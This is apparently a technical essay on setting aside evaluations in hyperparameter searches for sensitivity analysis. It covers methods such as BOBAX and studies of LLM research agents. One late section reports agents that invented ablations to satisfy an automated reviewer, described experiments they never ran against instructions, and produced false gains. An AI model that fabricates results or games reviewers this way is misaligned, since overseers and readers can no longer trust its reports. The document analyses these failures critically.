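All these experiments scored a search by the best configuration it found. The researchers did not check whether a record with a 30% block gave more accurate sensitivity indices or partial dependence plots than one with a 10% block. A larger block that doubled the explanatory coverage but left the optimum unchanged would therefore have counted as no improvement. The next section covers experiments that measure both how a reserve affects the search and how much it improves the sensitivity analysis.

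These benchmarks measured how much a reserve hurts the search on problems without noise. Bossek and colleagues used mathematical functions. The tasks in *mlr3mbo* imitate real tuning problems, but a model fitted to earlier results supplies the performance of each configuration, so repeating an evaluation always gives the same result. Real training runs are noisy. According to the theory in the previous section, noise should make a reserve less harmful, but none of these benchmarks tested that.

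### What 40 of 200 evaluations should cost

In *mlr3mbo*, a search with an initial block of 25% of the budget lost between 1% and 11% of the advantage over random search that it had with a block of 5%, depending on the tasks and the version of the optimizer. A reserve of 20% at the start should lose slightly less. When every fourth evaluation was random, the loss was between 2% and 9%.

For the running case, it is reasonable to expect the reserve to reduce the search's advantage over random search by about 5%, and cautious to expect 10%. If random search with 200 evaluations reaches an accuracy of 90% and Bayesian optimization reaches 92%, the team should expect about 91.9% with the reserve, or 91.8% on the cautious estimate.

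These figures are averages over many tasks. A project loses more than the average if its search would have made a big improvement in the last 40 evaluations. Some projects may also gain from the reserve, as the searches in the first two rows of De Ath and colleagues' table did.

If the reserve comes at the start, only 20 to 30 of its 40 evaluations are extra, since the search needs an initial block anyway. All 40 are extra if the reserve is saved for the end. The search would then still have about 150 guided evaluations, as many as with an initial block of 25%, but it would begin with a poorer surrogate model. The loss is therefore likely to be somewhat larger than with that block, though none of these benchmarks tested a reserve saved for the end.

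## Experiments that pick evaluations for the sake of the explanation

The benchmarks in the previous section spread the reserved evaluations evenly or at random. A program can also choose each evaluation by how much it is expected to improve a particular plot or sensitivity index. Some of the researchers who split the search space to get better partial dependence plots later built such a program, BOBAX, and measured how much it improved the plots' accuracy and how much it worsened the search results.

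### Bayesian algorithm execution

BOBAX adapts a method from *Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (Neiswanger, Wang and Ermon, 2021) for questions that an algorithm could answer if it could run as many evaluations as it needed. For example, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a road network, but it has to look up the length of many stretches of road, which is a problem if a survey team has to measure each one.

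Their method, BAX, runs the algorithm on a surrogate model instead. Because the model is uncertain, the program draws several plausible versions of the terrain from it and runs Dijkstra's algorithm on each, which produces several different routes. It then surveys the place where a real measurement should most reduce the uncertainty about the true route. On three networks, BAX found the true route with 5 to 547 times fewer evaluations than Dijkstra's algorithm. A rival program that always surveyed the most uncertain place learned more about the terrain as a whole but failed to find the true route, even with far more evaluations.

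The same approach works for any goal that a user can write as an algorithm. *Targeted materials discovery using Bayesian algorithm execution* (2023) applies it to the search for materials with specified properties. In BOBAX, the algorithm is the procedure for drawing a partial dependence plot.

### One iteration of BOBAX

The user chooses a number k. In every k-th iteration, the program picks a configuration for the sake of the plot, and in the others it uses expected improvement. With k = 5, a fifth of the evaluations are chosen for the plot, as in the running case.

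Suppose an engineer wants a plot for x1 in the example with two settings. The search has 24 results, most with x1 near 0.8, and the 25th evaluation is for the plot. The program first fits its surrogate model, a *Gaussian process*, which treats the results at any set of configurations as jointly normal, with correlations that shrink as the configurations get further apart.

Next, the program lists the configurations needed for the plot. Combining 10 evenly spaced values of x1 with 10 random values of x2 gives 100 configurations. The losses at all 100 would be enough to draw the plot exactly, so the program looks for the candidate whose result would give the most information about those losses.

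Calculating this directly would mean refitting the model for every possible result at every candidate. But the information that one quantity gives about another is the same in both directions, so the program can ask how much the 100 values would tell it about the candidate:

Gain(x) = H[y | results so far] − average of H[y | results so far and the 100 values]

Here y is the result at candidate x, and H is its *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The program draws a plausible version of the loss function from the model, treats its 100 values as measurements, and computes how uncertain y would still be. Moosbauer and colleagues average this over 20 draws.

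For a normal distribution, the gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the standard deviation before the evaluation to the standard deviation after it. At x1 = 0.8, where the search has many results, the standard deviation might fall from 0.011 to 0.010, a gain of 0.10. At x1 = 0.2, it might fall from 0.20 to 0.02, a gain of 2.3. The program computes the gain for 1,500 random candidates and evaluates the one with the highest gain, which here would be near x1 = 0.2. It then adds the result to the surrogate model and returns to expected improvement for the 26th evaluation.

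In the experiments, choosing a configuration for the plot took between a few seconds and a few minutes, which hardly matters if an evaluation takes hours. In *Practical Bayesian Algorithm Execution via Posterior Sampling*, Cheng, Desautels and colleagues (2024) consider such calculations generally too computationally demanding and propose a simpler method. It suits questions whose answer is a set of configurations, such as all those above a threshold, whereas a partial dependence plot is an average over the whole space.

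### What the score rewards

Neiswanger and colleagues warn that a score based on every value an algorithm looks up can waste evaluations on values that barely affect its output. Moosbauer and colleagues reply, correctly, that all the values count equally in a partial dependence plot. But the plot needs only 10 averages, while the score measures how much is learned about all 100 values. Since those 100 configurations cover the whole space, the chosen evaluations will tend to spread over it too. Moosbauer and colleagues describe the method as another way of covering the space efficiently.

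The score also doesn't depend on how good or bad the results are. In a Gaussian process with fixed parameters, the uncertainty at a configuration depends on where the other evaluations are, not on their results. All 20 draws therefore give the same answer if they use the same 100 configurations. In BOBAX, the results still influence the picks indirectly, because they determine where expected improvement places its evaluations. A program that used only the plot score could choose all its configurations before evaluating any of them.

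### Five synthetic functions

Moosbauer and colleagues tested BOBAX on five standard functions with two to six settings. They gave each search 30 evaluations per setting, or 60 to 180 in total, and repeated it 20 times. BOBAX used k = 2, which gives half the evaluations to the plot. BAX used the plot score for every evaluation. They fixed the engineer's question in advance as the plot for the first setting.

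The table shows the average difference between the estimated and true curves, and the simple regret. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Plot error, half the budget | Plot error, full budget | Regret, quarter of the budget | Regret, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 0 | 2.42 | 951 |
| Expected improvement | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| BAX | −0.20 | 0.00 | 2.27 | 1,409 |
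| BOBAX | −0.16 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 3.26 |

The five functions have different scales, so the researchers report each number relative to a baseline, which is random search for the plot error and expected improvement for the regret. The baseline scores 0, and a score of 0.67 means an error 67% higher than the baseline's.

BOBAX clearly improved the plots. With the full budget, its plot error was 3% above that of random search, while the error of plain expected improvement was 67% above it. BOBAX's error was therefore nearly 40% lower than that of an ordinary search. On one function, the plots from ordinary searches showed the wrong ranking of the setting's values.

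BAX and BOBAX had their biggest advantage over random search halfway through the budget. This advantage had disappeared by the end, presumably because enough random points also cover a small space well.

### Is there "no relevant loss"?

Moosbauer and colleagues conclude that BOBAX improves the plots without a relevant loss of optimization performance. However, its regret was 4.26 times that of expected improvement. The difference looks small beside random search, which scores 951 on a scale where expected improvement scores 0 and BOBAX scores 3.26.

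Whether that matters depends on the size of the regret. If random search ended 1 percentage point short of the optimum, then at these ratios expected improvement would end about 0.001 points short and BOBAX about 0.0045, a difference few engineers would care about. Averages of such ratios can also depend heavily on a few searches that happened to end almost exactly at the optimum.

The loss is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. Expected improvement halved random search's regret about ten times, and BOBAX halved it about eight times. One would expect a gap like this, since BOBAX gives half its evaluations to something other than the search. On a harder problem, where the search is still far from the optimum when the budget runs out, falling two halvings short could be a serious loss.

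The loss is also more noticeable if someone stops the search early. After a quarter of the budget, BOBAX's regret was 2.7 times that of expected improvement, and random search was not much worse at 3.4 times.

Reserving a fifth of the budget should hinder the search less than reserving half. In an additional comparison, the researchers ranked 17 methods by plot error and by regret and averaged the two ranks, so a lower score is better. BOBAX scored 4.88 with k = 2 and 5.08 with k = 5, while expected improvement alone scored 6.28. Making every fifth evaluation random scored 5.73. That is almost half the gain over expected improvement alone that BOBAX achieved at k = 5, and it requires no special software.

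Before testing BOBAX, the researchers set the parameters of the Gaussian process for each function by fitting it to 200 random points. They did not count these evaluations, which outnumber those in the largest search budget. Every method got the same parameters, so the comparison is fair, but a real project would have to estimate them from the results of its own search. Moosbauer and colleagues call good parameters crucial for the method.

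### Stopping when the plot is precise enough

In the adaptive version, a-BOBAX, the user sets how precise the plot must be. The program alternates between the two scores until the plot's confidence band is narrow enough on average, then uses only expected improvement.

Moosbauer and colleagues tested it on neural networks for 15 classification datasets, tuning five settings (learning rate, dropout, momentum, weight decay and maximum number of units). They required a precision of ±1.5 percentage points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes). The program scored candidates for all five plots together. On the synthetic functions, this joint score had been as good for the first setting and somewhat better for the full set, so the engineer does not have to choose one setting in advance.

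| Method | Iterations to reach ±1.5 points | Final plot error | Final classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14.9 | 0.49 | 22.56% |
| Expected improvement | 22.6 | 0.57 | 19.38% |
| BAX | 9.9 | 0.51 | 23.97% |
| a-BOBAX | 11.6 | 0.52 | 19.94% |

a-BOBAX reached the required precision in about half as many iterations as plain optimization. The engineer could look at the plots sooner and, for instance, change the range of a setting while most of the budget was still left.

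The final plots were much closer in accuracy. The error was 0.52 with a-BOBAX and 0.57 with expected improvement, a reduction of about 9%, compared with nearly 40% on the synthetic functions. One reason is that a-BOBAX stops working on the plots early. But BAX never stopped, and its error was still 0.51, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the surrogate model and not from where the evaluations were. This also limits the stopping rule, since a narrow band around a wrong curve satisfies it too.

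The classification error was 0.56 percentage points higher with a-BOBAX than with expected improvement. Expected improvement was 3.18 points better than random search, so a-BOBAX lost about 18% of that advantage. The benchmarks in the previous section suggested that reserving a fifth of the budget would lose 5% to 10%. Yet if a-BOBAX needed 11.6 iterations and used every second one for the plots, it gave up only about six evaluations.

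That is a surprisingly large loss for six evaluations. The average may include datasets on which the plots took much longer to become precise, since Moosbauer and colleagues report that the results depended strongly on the dataset. The loss may also be partly due to chance. Half a percentage point is small compared with the gap between random search and optimization, but it would matter to a team tuning its network for the last half point.

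### Sobol' indices and the trouble with ratios

Other researchers don't search for a good configuration and choose every evaluation for sensitivity analysis. This is a form of *active learning*, in which a program uses the data it has to decide what to measure next. A team that reserves evaluations for use before its search could choose them this way.

*On Active Learning for Gaussian Process-based Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Chauhan, Ojeda-Tuz and colleagues, 2023) targets first-order Sobol' indices. Each index is the variance of the average curve for one setting divided by the total variance. Better estimates of both variances can make the estimate of the index worse. Suppose the true variances are 8 and 10, so the index is 0.8. Early estimates of 4 and 5 are both far too low but give the correct index. Later estimates of 7 and 8 are both closer to the true values but give an index of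 0.875.

Their acquisition function, MUSIC, concentrates on the upper part of the ratio. For each setting i, it computes

(m(xᵢ) − m(xᵢ*))² + s²(xᵢ)

where m(xᵢ) is the predicted average performance when setting i has the value xᵢ, xᵢ* is the nearest value that the program has already tried, and s is the uncertainty of the average. The score is high where the curve changes quickly or where the program knows little about it. MUSIC adds up the scores for all settings and gives extra weight to configurations far from earlier ones, so that the evaluations don't bunch together. A variant that puts more emphasis on uncertainty generally worked better.

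Chauhan and colleagues tested MUSIC on functions with 2, 3, 5 and 15 settings, with budgets of up to 500 evaluations for the larger ones. They compared it with random points rather than a space-filling design, so the results probably overstate what a team would save by switching from a Latin hypercube. With five settings, its best versions gave more accurate indices than random points. The problem with ratios appeared with three settings, where one version estimated both variances very accurately, but its indices for the two important settings were no better than those from random points. With 15 settings, no version beat random points.

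MUSIC was good at identifying settings that hardly matter. If a sensitivity index is close to zero, its error depends almost entirely on the numerator, which is the part MUSIC improves.

That was useful in a wind tunnel at the University of Florida, where Chauhan and colleagues used an early version of the method. Ten settings described the arrangement of the 1,116 movable blocks that make up the tunnel's floor. The team began with a Latin hypercube of 30 experiments and let the program choose 270 more. At 20 minutes each, the 300 experiments took about 100 hours. Only two settings had a considerable effect of their own, and a third mattered through interactions with them, so the team fixed the other seven. This shows that the method works on real equipment, but the team ran no spread-out design for comparison. The 300 experiments are also more than seven times the reserve in the running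 case.

### Measuring slopes instead of variances

A *derivative-based sensitivity measure* describes how steeply performance changes with a setting, on average over the space. The most common version averages the squared slope:

Dᵢ = average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

For the loss (x1 − 0.8)² + 0.1·x2, the slope is 2(x1 − 0.8) for x1 and 0.1 for x2. Averaged over settings between 0 and 1, the squared slopes are 0.69 for x1 and 0.01 for x2.

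These measures are easier to estimate than Sobol' indices, because the slope of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process. They also give an upper bound on the total Sobol' index. If a setting varies uniformly from 0 to 1 and independently of the others, the bound is Dᵢ/(π²·Var(Y)). For x2, this is 2.8%, just above the true 2.3%. For x1, it is 193%, which is uninformative because the index can't exceed 100%. A derivative-based measure can therefore show that a setting is unimportant, but Lambert and colleagues point out that it is not suitable for ranking the important ones.

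Belakaria and colleagues developed the first acquisition functions that directly target these measures. The most successful kind estimates how much a new result at x would reduce the uncertainty about the slopes at x:

Gain(x) = sum over all settings of log(σᵢ before / σᵢ after)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the slope for setting i. The program infers slopes from pairs of nearby results, so using this score tends to select configurations next to ones it has already evaluated, whereas a space-filling design spreads configurations apart.

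The team tested the method on 13 problems with 2 to 20 settings, including simulations of car safety. Each run had five random evaluations and 30 chosen ones. At this budget, targeting the slopes almost always gave more accurate measures than spreading points evenly or reducing uncertainty about performance in general. The main exception was a function with six settings, where evenly spread points did unusually well.

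The researchers also tried a simple imitation, giving each point in a space-filling design a close neighbour. This should also help with estimating slopes, but the results were generally no better than with the plain design, so the program's choice of where to put the pairs evidently matters.

Staying close to earlier evaluations can become a weakness when there are many settings. On the two largest problems, a simpler score that selects points where the slopes are most uncertain did as well or better, probably because it explores more.

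All these tests were free of noise, which makes close pairs much less useful. If repeated results have a standard deviation of 0.01, a slope estimated from two points 0.05 apart has a standard error of 0.28, compared with 0.028 for points 0.5 apart. A program that knows the noise level can move its points further apart, but then its picks would look more like a space-filling design and the advantage would probably shrink.

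### Looking at the whole space

Lambert and colleagues object that this score uses the slopes only at the candidate and treats the slopes for different settings as unrelated. Their own acquisition function adds up all the squared slopes at a large set of points spread over the space, about 50 per setting. They then select the new evaluation that would most reduce the variance of this sum.

The answer depends on the result, which the program does not have yet. It therefore draws several hypothetical results from the surrogate model, updates the model with each, and averages the remaining variance. This takes a lot of memory, so the researchers divide the points into clusters and ignore the correlations between clusters.

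In their tests, each run began with five Sobol' points per setting and added 10 more evaluations per setting. The new method consistently gave the most accurate derivative-based measures. For total Sobol' indices, it was about as good as the other methods and sometimes better, though adding random points occasionally gave the best result. A team that wants Sobol' indices therefore can't count on a method designed for derivative-based measures to save evaluations.

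Belakaria and colleagues also tried scores that consider the whole space, but found them no better than the local ones, though they took much longer to compute. The results may differ because Lambert and colleagues treat all the slopes jointly. Lambert and colleagues also ran longer tests, with 15 evaluations per setting, while Belakaria and colleagues used 35 in total for most functions.

Some scores fail badly, including one of the alternatives that Lambert and colleagues tried, which always selected the configuration where the slopes were most uncertain. On a function with two settings, it concentrated evaluations on the edges of the space and often repeated a configuration, because one more result there did little to reduce the uncertainty about the slope.

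They also applied their method to a simulator of grass strips that keep pesticides out of streams. Two of its seven inputs describe the soil, and many combinations of those two are physically impossible. To avoid wasting evaluations on such soils, the researchers lowered the score for combinations outside the realistic range. A team that chooses its reserved evaluations automatically needs a similar safeguard if some configurations make no sense or could damage equipment.

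### When a fixed design is better

All these methods normally choose one evaluation at a time. If each evaluation takes six hours, 40 in a row take 10 days, whereas a team with 40 machines can finish a 40-point Latin hypercube in six hours. The delay matters less for BOBAX, because the search also waits for each result.

A program doesn't always have to choose evaluations one at a time. Krause and Guestrin, in *Nonmyopic Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, ask when sequential choices do significantly better than locations fixed in advance. Evaluation results don't affect BOBAX's plot score as long as the model's parameters stay the same, so a team could choose 40 configurations beforehand and run them all at once. The results start to matter when the program uses them to update the parameters, or when the target depends on them. Squared slopes are one such target, because the uncertainty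 of a square depends on how steep the slope seems to be.

A fixed design is also better if nobody knows yet what the engineer will ask. Pairs of neighbouring points are good for estimating slopes but leave larger gaps elsewhere, which makes it harder to find where the system fails. In Neiswanger and colleagues' road maps, the surveys that pinned down the route likewise left most of the terrain unexplored. A Latin hypercube is rarely the best design for any single question, but it is reasonable for many. BOBAX lies in between, because its plot score covers the whole space.

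The most serious risk is a wrong surrogate model. *Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter, contrasts designs that spread out the points with designs that assume a Gaussian process with particular parameters. Suppose the first 20 results happen to show little effect of x3, so the fitted model predicts that performance hardly changes with x3. The program then treats configurations that differ only in x3 as near duplicates and calculates almost no gain from testing another value of x3. If x3 matters in a part of the space that those 20 results missed, the program may never detect its effect. A Latin hypercube tests x3 over its whole range, whatever the model predicts.

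The experiments give little idea of how often this happens. Moosbauer and colleagues largely avoided the problem by fitting the parameters to 200 random points beforehand, and most of the other tests used smooth mathematical functions, which suit a Gaussian process.

In the running case, the team could split its 40 evaluations between the two approaches. It could run 20 as a Latin hypercube at the start, then use every ninth of the remaining 180 evaluations, another 20 in total, for the plots. The first 20 would provide initial estimates of the model's parameters and some coverage that does not depend on the model. If the later picks gave results far outside the model's prediction intervals, the team could switch the rest of them back to spread-out points.

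## How automated research systems spend their evaluations

The optimizers described so far choose their next configuration by a fixed rule. Automated research systems increasingly leave this choice to an *agent*, a large language model that reads the earlier results, decides what to try next and often writes the code for it. An agent has no acquisition function to inspect, so finding out how widely it explores requires looking at its search records.

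### Nine search methods on one training script

In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, an agent repeatedly edits the script that trains a small language model and keeps the edits that improve its score. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text, so lower is better. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search methods on this task. Eight chose values for the same 14 settings, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates, while the ninth edited the code freely. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, and the team ran every search with three random seeds. A successful trial took five minutes.

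The table shows seven of the nine. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) favours values that are more common among good configurations than among poor ones. CMA-ES draws configurations from a normal distribution and shifts it towards good results. Centaur is CMA-ES with a language model that may replace the proposed configuration in about 30% of trials.

| Method | Trials in 24 hours | Out of memory | Spread per setting | Best bits per byte |
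|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing the 14 settings | 289 | 1% | 0.035 | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 568 | 56% | 0.273 | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code | 324 | 12% | – | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 336 | 16% | 0.158 | 0.9785 |
| SMAC | 431 | 36% | 0.238 | 0.9778 |
| TPE | 317 | 11% | 0.196 | 0.9768 |
| Centaur | 334 | 15% | 0.115 | 0.9763 |

The spread is the standard deviation of a setting's values divided by its range, averaged over the 13 numeric settings and calculated only from trials that fitted in memory. Values drawn evenly from the whole range would have a spread of 0.289. The agent's spread of 0.035 is equivalent to drawing values evenly from 12% of the range.

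Bayesian optimization narrows its search because it has found something good, which this agent had not done. The agent started from a configuration that scored about 0.991, ended at 0.9904 and did worse than random search, so replacing a fifth of its trials with random ones would have risked almost nothing.

TPE reached a much better result with 72% of random search's spread. But a search narrows the settings that matter most, and an average across settings can hide how little the record covers them. In the two-setting example from the first section, the search narrowed x1 to a tenth of its range while x2 kept its full range. The average spread would be 0.16, about the same as for CMA-ES in the table, but nobody could learn much about x1 from those evaluations.

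The agents in the table ran on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model well behind today's best. Ferreira and colleagues tried stronger models only for editing code and in Centaur, so a current agent might explore the 14 settings more widely. The agent's goal matters too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well agents plan experiments to identify the right mechanism among several candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it more accurately than either a Latin hypercube or Bayesian optimization, and its experiments were less evenly spread than the hypercube's. A narrow choice of experiments can therefore work well for identifying a mechanism, provided that someone has already listed the candidates and asked the agent to tell them apart.

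### What 100 random trials would cost

More than half of the random trials in the autoresearch comparison ran out of memory, which sounds like a strong argument against a random reserve. But a failed trial took less than 30 seconds. Of 100 random trials, about 56 would fail and 44 would give a usable result, so the total time would be at most

56 × 0.5 + 44 × 5 = 248 minutes

or just over four hours. That is 17% of the 24 hours, and 5.6 minutes per usable result instead of five. At this rate 568 trials would take 23.5 hours, which agrees with the random searches in the study.

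With 17% less time, TPE would complete about 262 trials instead of 317. The benchmark experiments suggested that a reserve of roughly this size loses 5% to 10% of a search's advantage over random search. Here the advantage is 0.0105 bits per byte, so the expected loss is between 0.0005 and 0.001. The standard deviation of TPE's results across seeds was larger, at 0.0019.

Forty-four results, only about three per setting, could reveal a dominant setting but little more. Fifteen evaluations per setting were enough for Lambert and colleagues' easier functions, but here that would require 210 usable results and take nearly 20 of the 24 hours.

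The usable results are also an uneven sample of the search space. Trials with large models or large batches are the most likely to run out of memory, so small models and batches are overrepresented among the successful trials. A Latin hypercube would become unbalanced in the same way. The analyst can compute hyperparameter importance only for the region that fits in memory, and has to report that limit.

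The 56 failures are useful for finding out which settings cause a crash, but an analyst should study that separately from performance. Ferreira and colleagues gave every failed trial a score of 100 so that the optimizers would learn to avoid such configurations. With 56% of the scores at 100 and the rest near 1, the failures contribute a variance of about 0.56 × 0.44 × 99², or 2,400. If the usable results had a standard deviation of 0.1, they would add 0.004. A sensitivity index calculated from these raw scores would measure almost only memory use.

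### Focused agents score better

Most research agents edit code, and code has no ranges over which to measure a spread. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, got around this with a model that turns each version of a program into a list of numbers, so that programs with similar structure get similar numbers. They ran six agents on 18 machine learning tasks, with 100 trials per run, and measured where the programs went. One of their measures is the *effective dimension*:

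D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

Each λ is the variance of the programs along one independent direction. D is 10 if the variance is spread equally across ten directions, and 1 if it all lies in one.

The two best agents, AI Scientist-v2 and the autoresearch agent, had the lowest effective dimensions of the six. Across all runs, agents that improved early and moved far from the starting program in a few directions tended to score higher. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was not significantly associated with its score. A developer tuning an agent for performance therefore has little reason to make it explore evenly.

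A low effective dimension makes results hard to explain, because nobody can separate the effects of changes that always occur together. The autoresearch agent's record still helps somewhat, because the agent compares each edit with the best program so far. The record therefore contains many small before-and-after tests, although the program they start from keeps changing.

These associations don't prove that broader exploration hurts. Zou and colleagues also built an agent that starts with small improvements and opens several branches when progress stalls, and it beat all six of the others. When a search is stuck, some exploration is worth the evaluations it uses, as with the random ones in De Ath and colleagues' tests.

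Records from industry have the same gaps. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) replays past experiments on recommender systems to compare ways of choosing the next one. It notes that these experiments often extended promising paths and that the records cover only the branches someone ran. A replay therefore cannot show what an untried branch would have produced.

### 94% or 50%

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, went further and calculated importance from a record of agents' experiments. Over 27 days, two agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 10,469 experiments on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos. Each configuration combined a *backbone* (a pretrained network that turns video frames into features), an *encoder* that processes the features over time, and training settings. The discrete choices alone gave 108,000 combinations.

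Li grouped 838 experiments by architecture (backbone and encoder) and found that differences between the groups accounted for 94% of the variance in performance, and training settings for the other 6%. But the agents had used some architectures far more often than others. When Li drew 10 experiments from each of 11 architectures, the share explained by architecture fell to 50%.

Both figures can come from the same system. In this made-up example, the agents concentrated on two architectures and tuned both within a narrow range.

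| Architecture | Average score | Standard deviation | Experiments in the record | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.03 | 400 | 10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.03 | 400 | 10 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 |

In the full record, architecture accounts for 94% of the variance, because nearly all the data come from A and B, and results within each of them hardly vary. In the balanced sample, C and D count as much as A and B, and their results vary a great deal with the training settings, so architecture's share drops to 49%. Li's data may have had a different pattern, but the example shows how strongly such an index depends on what the agents chose to repeat.

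The 50% also doesn't measure how important architecture is over the whole space. Balancing changes how often each architecture appears, but the agents still picked the training settings within each one. If they kept the learning rate in a narrow range of good values, it will look unimportant however one balances the groups.

Calculating an index over the whole space requires configurations that the agents did not select. Li drew 172 such configurations at random as a baseline for the search and trained them from scratch. At 3 to 10 minutes each, they would take at most 29 hours of processor time, less than 1% of the campaign's 3,227 hours. They provide about 30 results per backbone, a reasonable basis for comparing backbones over the whole space.

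Li used them mainly to compare search performance. After 50 experiments, the best random configuration had an average precision (a score with a maximum of 1) of 0.965, and the agents' best had 0.985. Both scores are higher than 0.9245, which Li reports as the best result of the whole campaign, so they cannot come from the same measurement as that result. The 0.02 difference between the two scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

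Li did calculate importance from random configurations on a second dataset, using 31 experiments, and architecture accounted for 75% of the variance. However, fitting more group averages to 31 results explains more of the variance by chance. The reported test statistics imply that the architecture terms used about 17 of the 30 degrees of freedom, so they would explain about 57% of the variance on average even if the results were pure noise. The effect of the backbone was statistically significant by itself, and the best backbone was not the same as on the first dataset.

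The agents' instructions also contained something like a reserve, a diversity requirement that periodically forced them to explore again. Li measured the variety of configurations using entropy, which fell to about 0.8 (equivalent to two equally common configurations) when both agents settled on one backbone and later rose to 3.8 (equivalent to about 45). This must have widened the range of configurations that the record can help explain. But the agents still chose which unusual configurations to try, so the additional experiments are not an even sample.

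### Settings that did nothing

Four bugs make the campaign harder to interpret. One caused the system to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Another made it ignore the chosen loss function, and a third made it average the features over time regardless of the configured pooling method. The fourth made it process videos differently in training and evaluation. Li estimates that silent misconfigurations affected about 8,975 experiments before people found the causes. The agents had repaired many crashes by themselves, but these bugs didn't cause crashes.

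While the third bug was active, the record listed pooling methods that the system never applied. Any sensitivity index for pooling computed from those trials would be near zero, whatever pooling's true importance. A few pairs of trials that differed only in the pooling method could have raised suspicion, because the code may not be using a setting that never changes the result. An unexpected zero in a planned block is a reason to check the code before drawing conclusions about the system.

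Poor logging made even more data unusable. Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments had complete configuration records in a readable format, so Li had to leave almost nine-tenths of them out of the importance analysis.

### Ablation stages in research agents

Some systems set aside work to explain their results, nearly always as ablations of the best solution. AI Scientist-v2, a Sakana AI system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, works in four stages and reserves the last for ablations. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that instead spreads this work over the search, typically by alternating between testing single hypotheses in isolation and combining the best candidates.

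*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) builds on that system. The agent starts from a published paper and its code. In the first stage, it tries to get a new idea running within 12 iterations. In the second, it has up to 50 iterations to improve the method until it beats the published one. In the third, a language model proposes ablations from a description of the method, and a coding agent runs them. Each ablation removes a component or changes a numerical setting.

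The second stage ends at the first success, which may be luck. If a useless change has an even chance of scoring above the original, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five useless changes will. The third stage would then use ablations to explain a gain that does not exist. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have found some of its solutions by chance.

Their risk report lists worse failures:

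- When an automated reviewer complained of too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up.
- Finished papers described additional experiments that the system had never run, even though the instructions forbade this.
- The writing agent gave plausible but groundless reasons for good results and read more into figures than they contained.
- The coding agent sometimes produced false gains. In one task, it normalized the data batch by batch, although each batch contained only one of the two classes the method was supposed to distinguish.

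An ablation would not expose the faulty normalization, because removing it lowers the score, so it would appear in the ablation table as a valuable component.

The team reduced fabrication by giving the writing agent detailed, structured summaries of the real results, which helped more than telling it not to make things up. Converting ablation results into tables automatically also prevented many copying errors. Some false descriptions remained, and the automated reviewers could not detect them because they saw only the paper. Reserved evaluations are useful only if the reported results come from them, so readers need the raw record as well as the paper.

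Sakana AI's newer system, from October 2026, follows a more careful procedure, with a separate ablation phase after the search has selected a program (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026, *The Agentic Scientist*). An agent reads the differences between this program and the initial one and proposes ablations, each with a hypothesis. A second agent rejects proposals that are irrelevant or impractical, or that change more than one thing. The system then runs each ablation alongside the initial program and the selected program, unchanged, using several random seeds if necessary. This gives the fresh measurement of the selected program that a fair ablation needs. While the system writes its paper, another agent checks the numbers and claims against the data.

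In one project, the system studied how to combine small add-on modules that each store part of a long document. It tried new architectures, additional training objectives and fixed ways of merging the modules, but none of these got above 51.7% accuracy. Merging the modules according to the question reached 90.8%, and two smaller additions raised this to 98.0%. The system concluded in its paper that the main difficulty was selecting the right module for a question. The ablations support this for the final program, but they cannot show whether the rejected approaches were bad or just poorly tuned.

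Each ablation changes only one thing, so the procedure also misses components that can replace each other. Its results may not carry over to other tasks either. In another project, on a biologically inspired training method, one component was critical on a set of handwritten digits, while a different one mattered much more on a set of photographs.

*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends its whole budget on ablations. The agent works on models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, and counts a component as critical if removing it changes performance by at least 5%. It learns which kinds of ablation have large effects and tries more of those, with a bonus for kinds it has rarely tried and a penalty for long computing times. On three models, it identified the critical components with 93.3% accuracy, 53 percentage points better than a simple rule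 of thumb.

### Which ablations agents think of

A good ablation stage depends on choosing the right components to test. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) measured how well language models do this in two tasks. In the first, a model read 83 papers with the experiments removed and proposed five ablations for each. In the second, it read 350 complete conference submissions and named two missing ablations for each. Three language models judged the proposals by majority vote against the ablations that authors had run or reviewers had requested. All three were also among the models tested, so each helped judge its own proposals.

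The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of these ablations on average over the two tasks, and 33% of its proposals matched one. On a subset of the first task, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 on F1, which combines both rates, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

The benchmark may be too strict, since a proposal can be useful even if no author thought of it. Abramovich and Chechik checked this on 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals for the first task. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the papers, only 7 of the others were valuable, and the team could have skipped the remaining 40. The models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement, and often proposed changing a number instead. An orthogonal design depends less on this kind of judgement because it varies every setting on the list.

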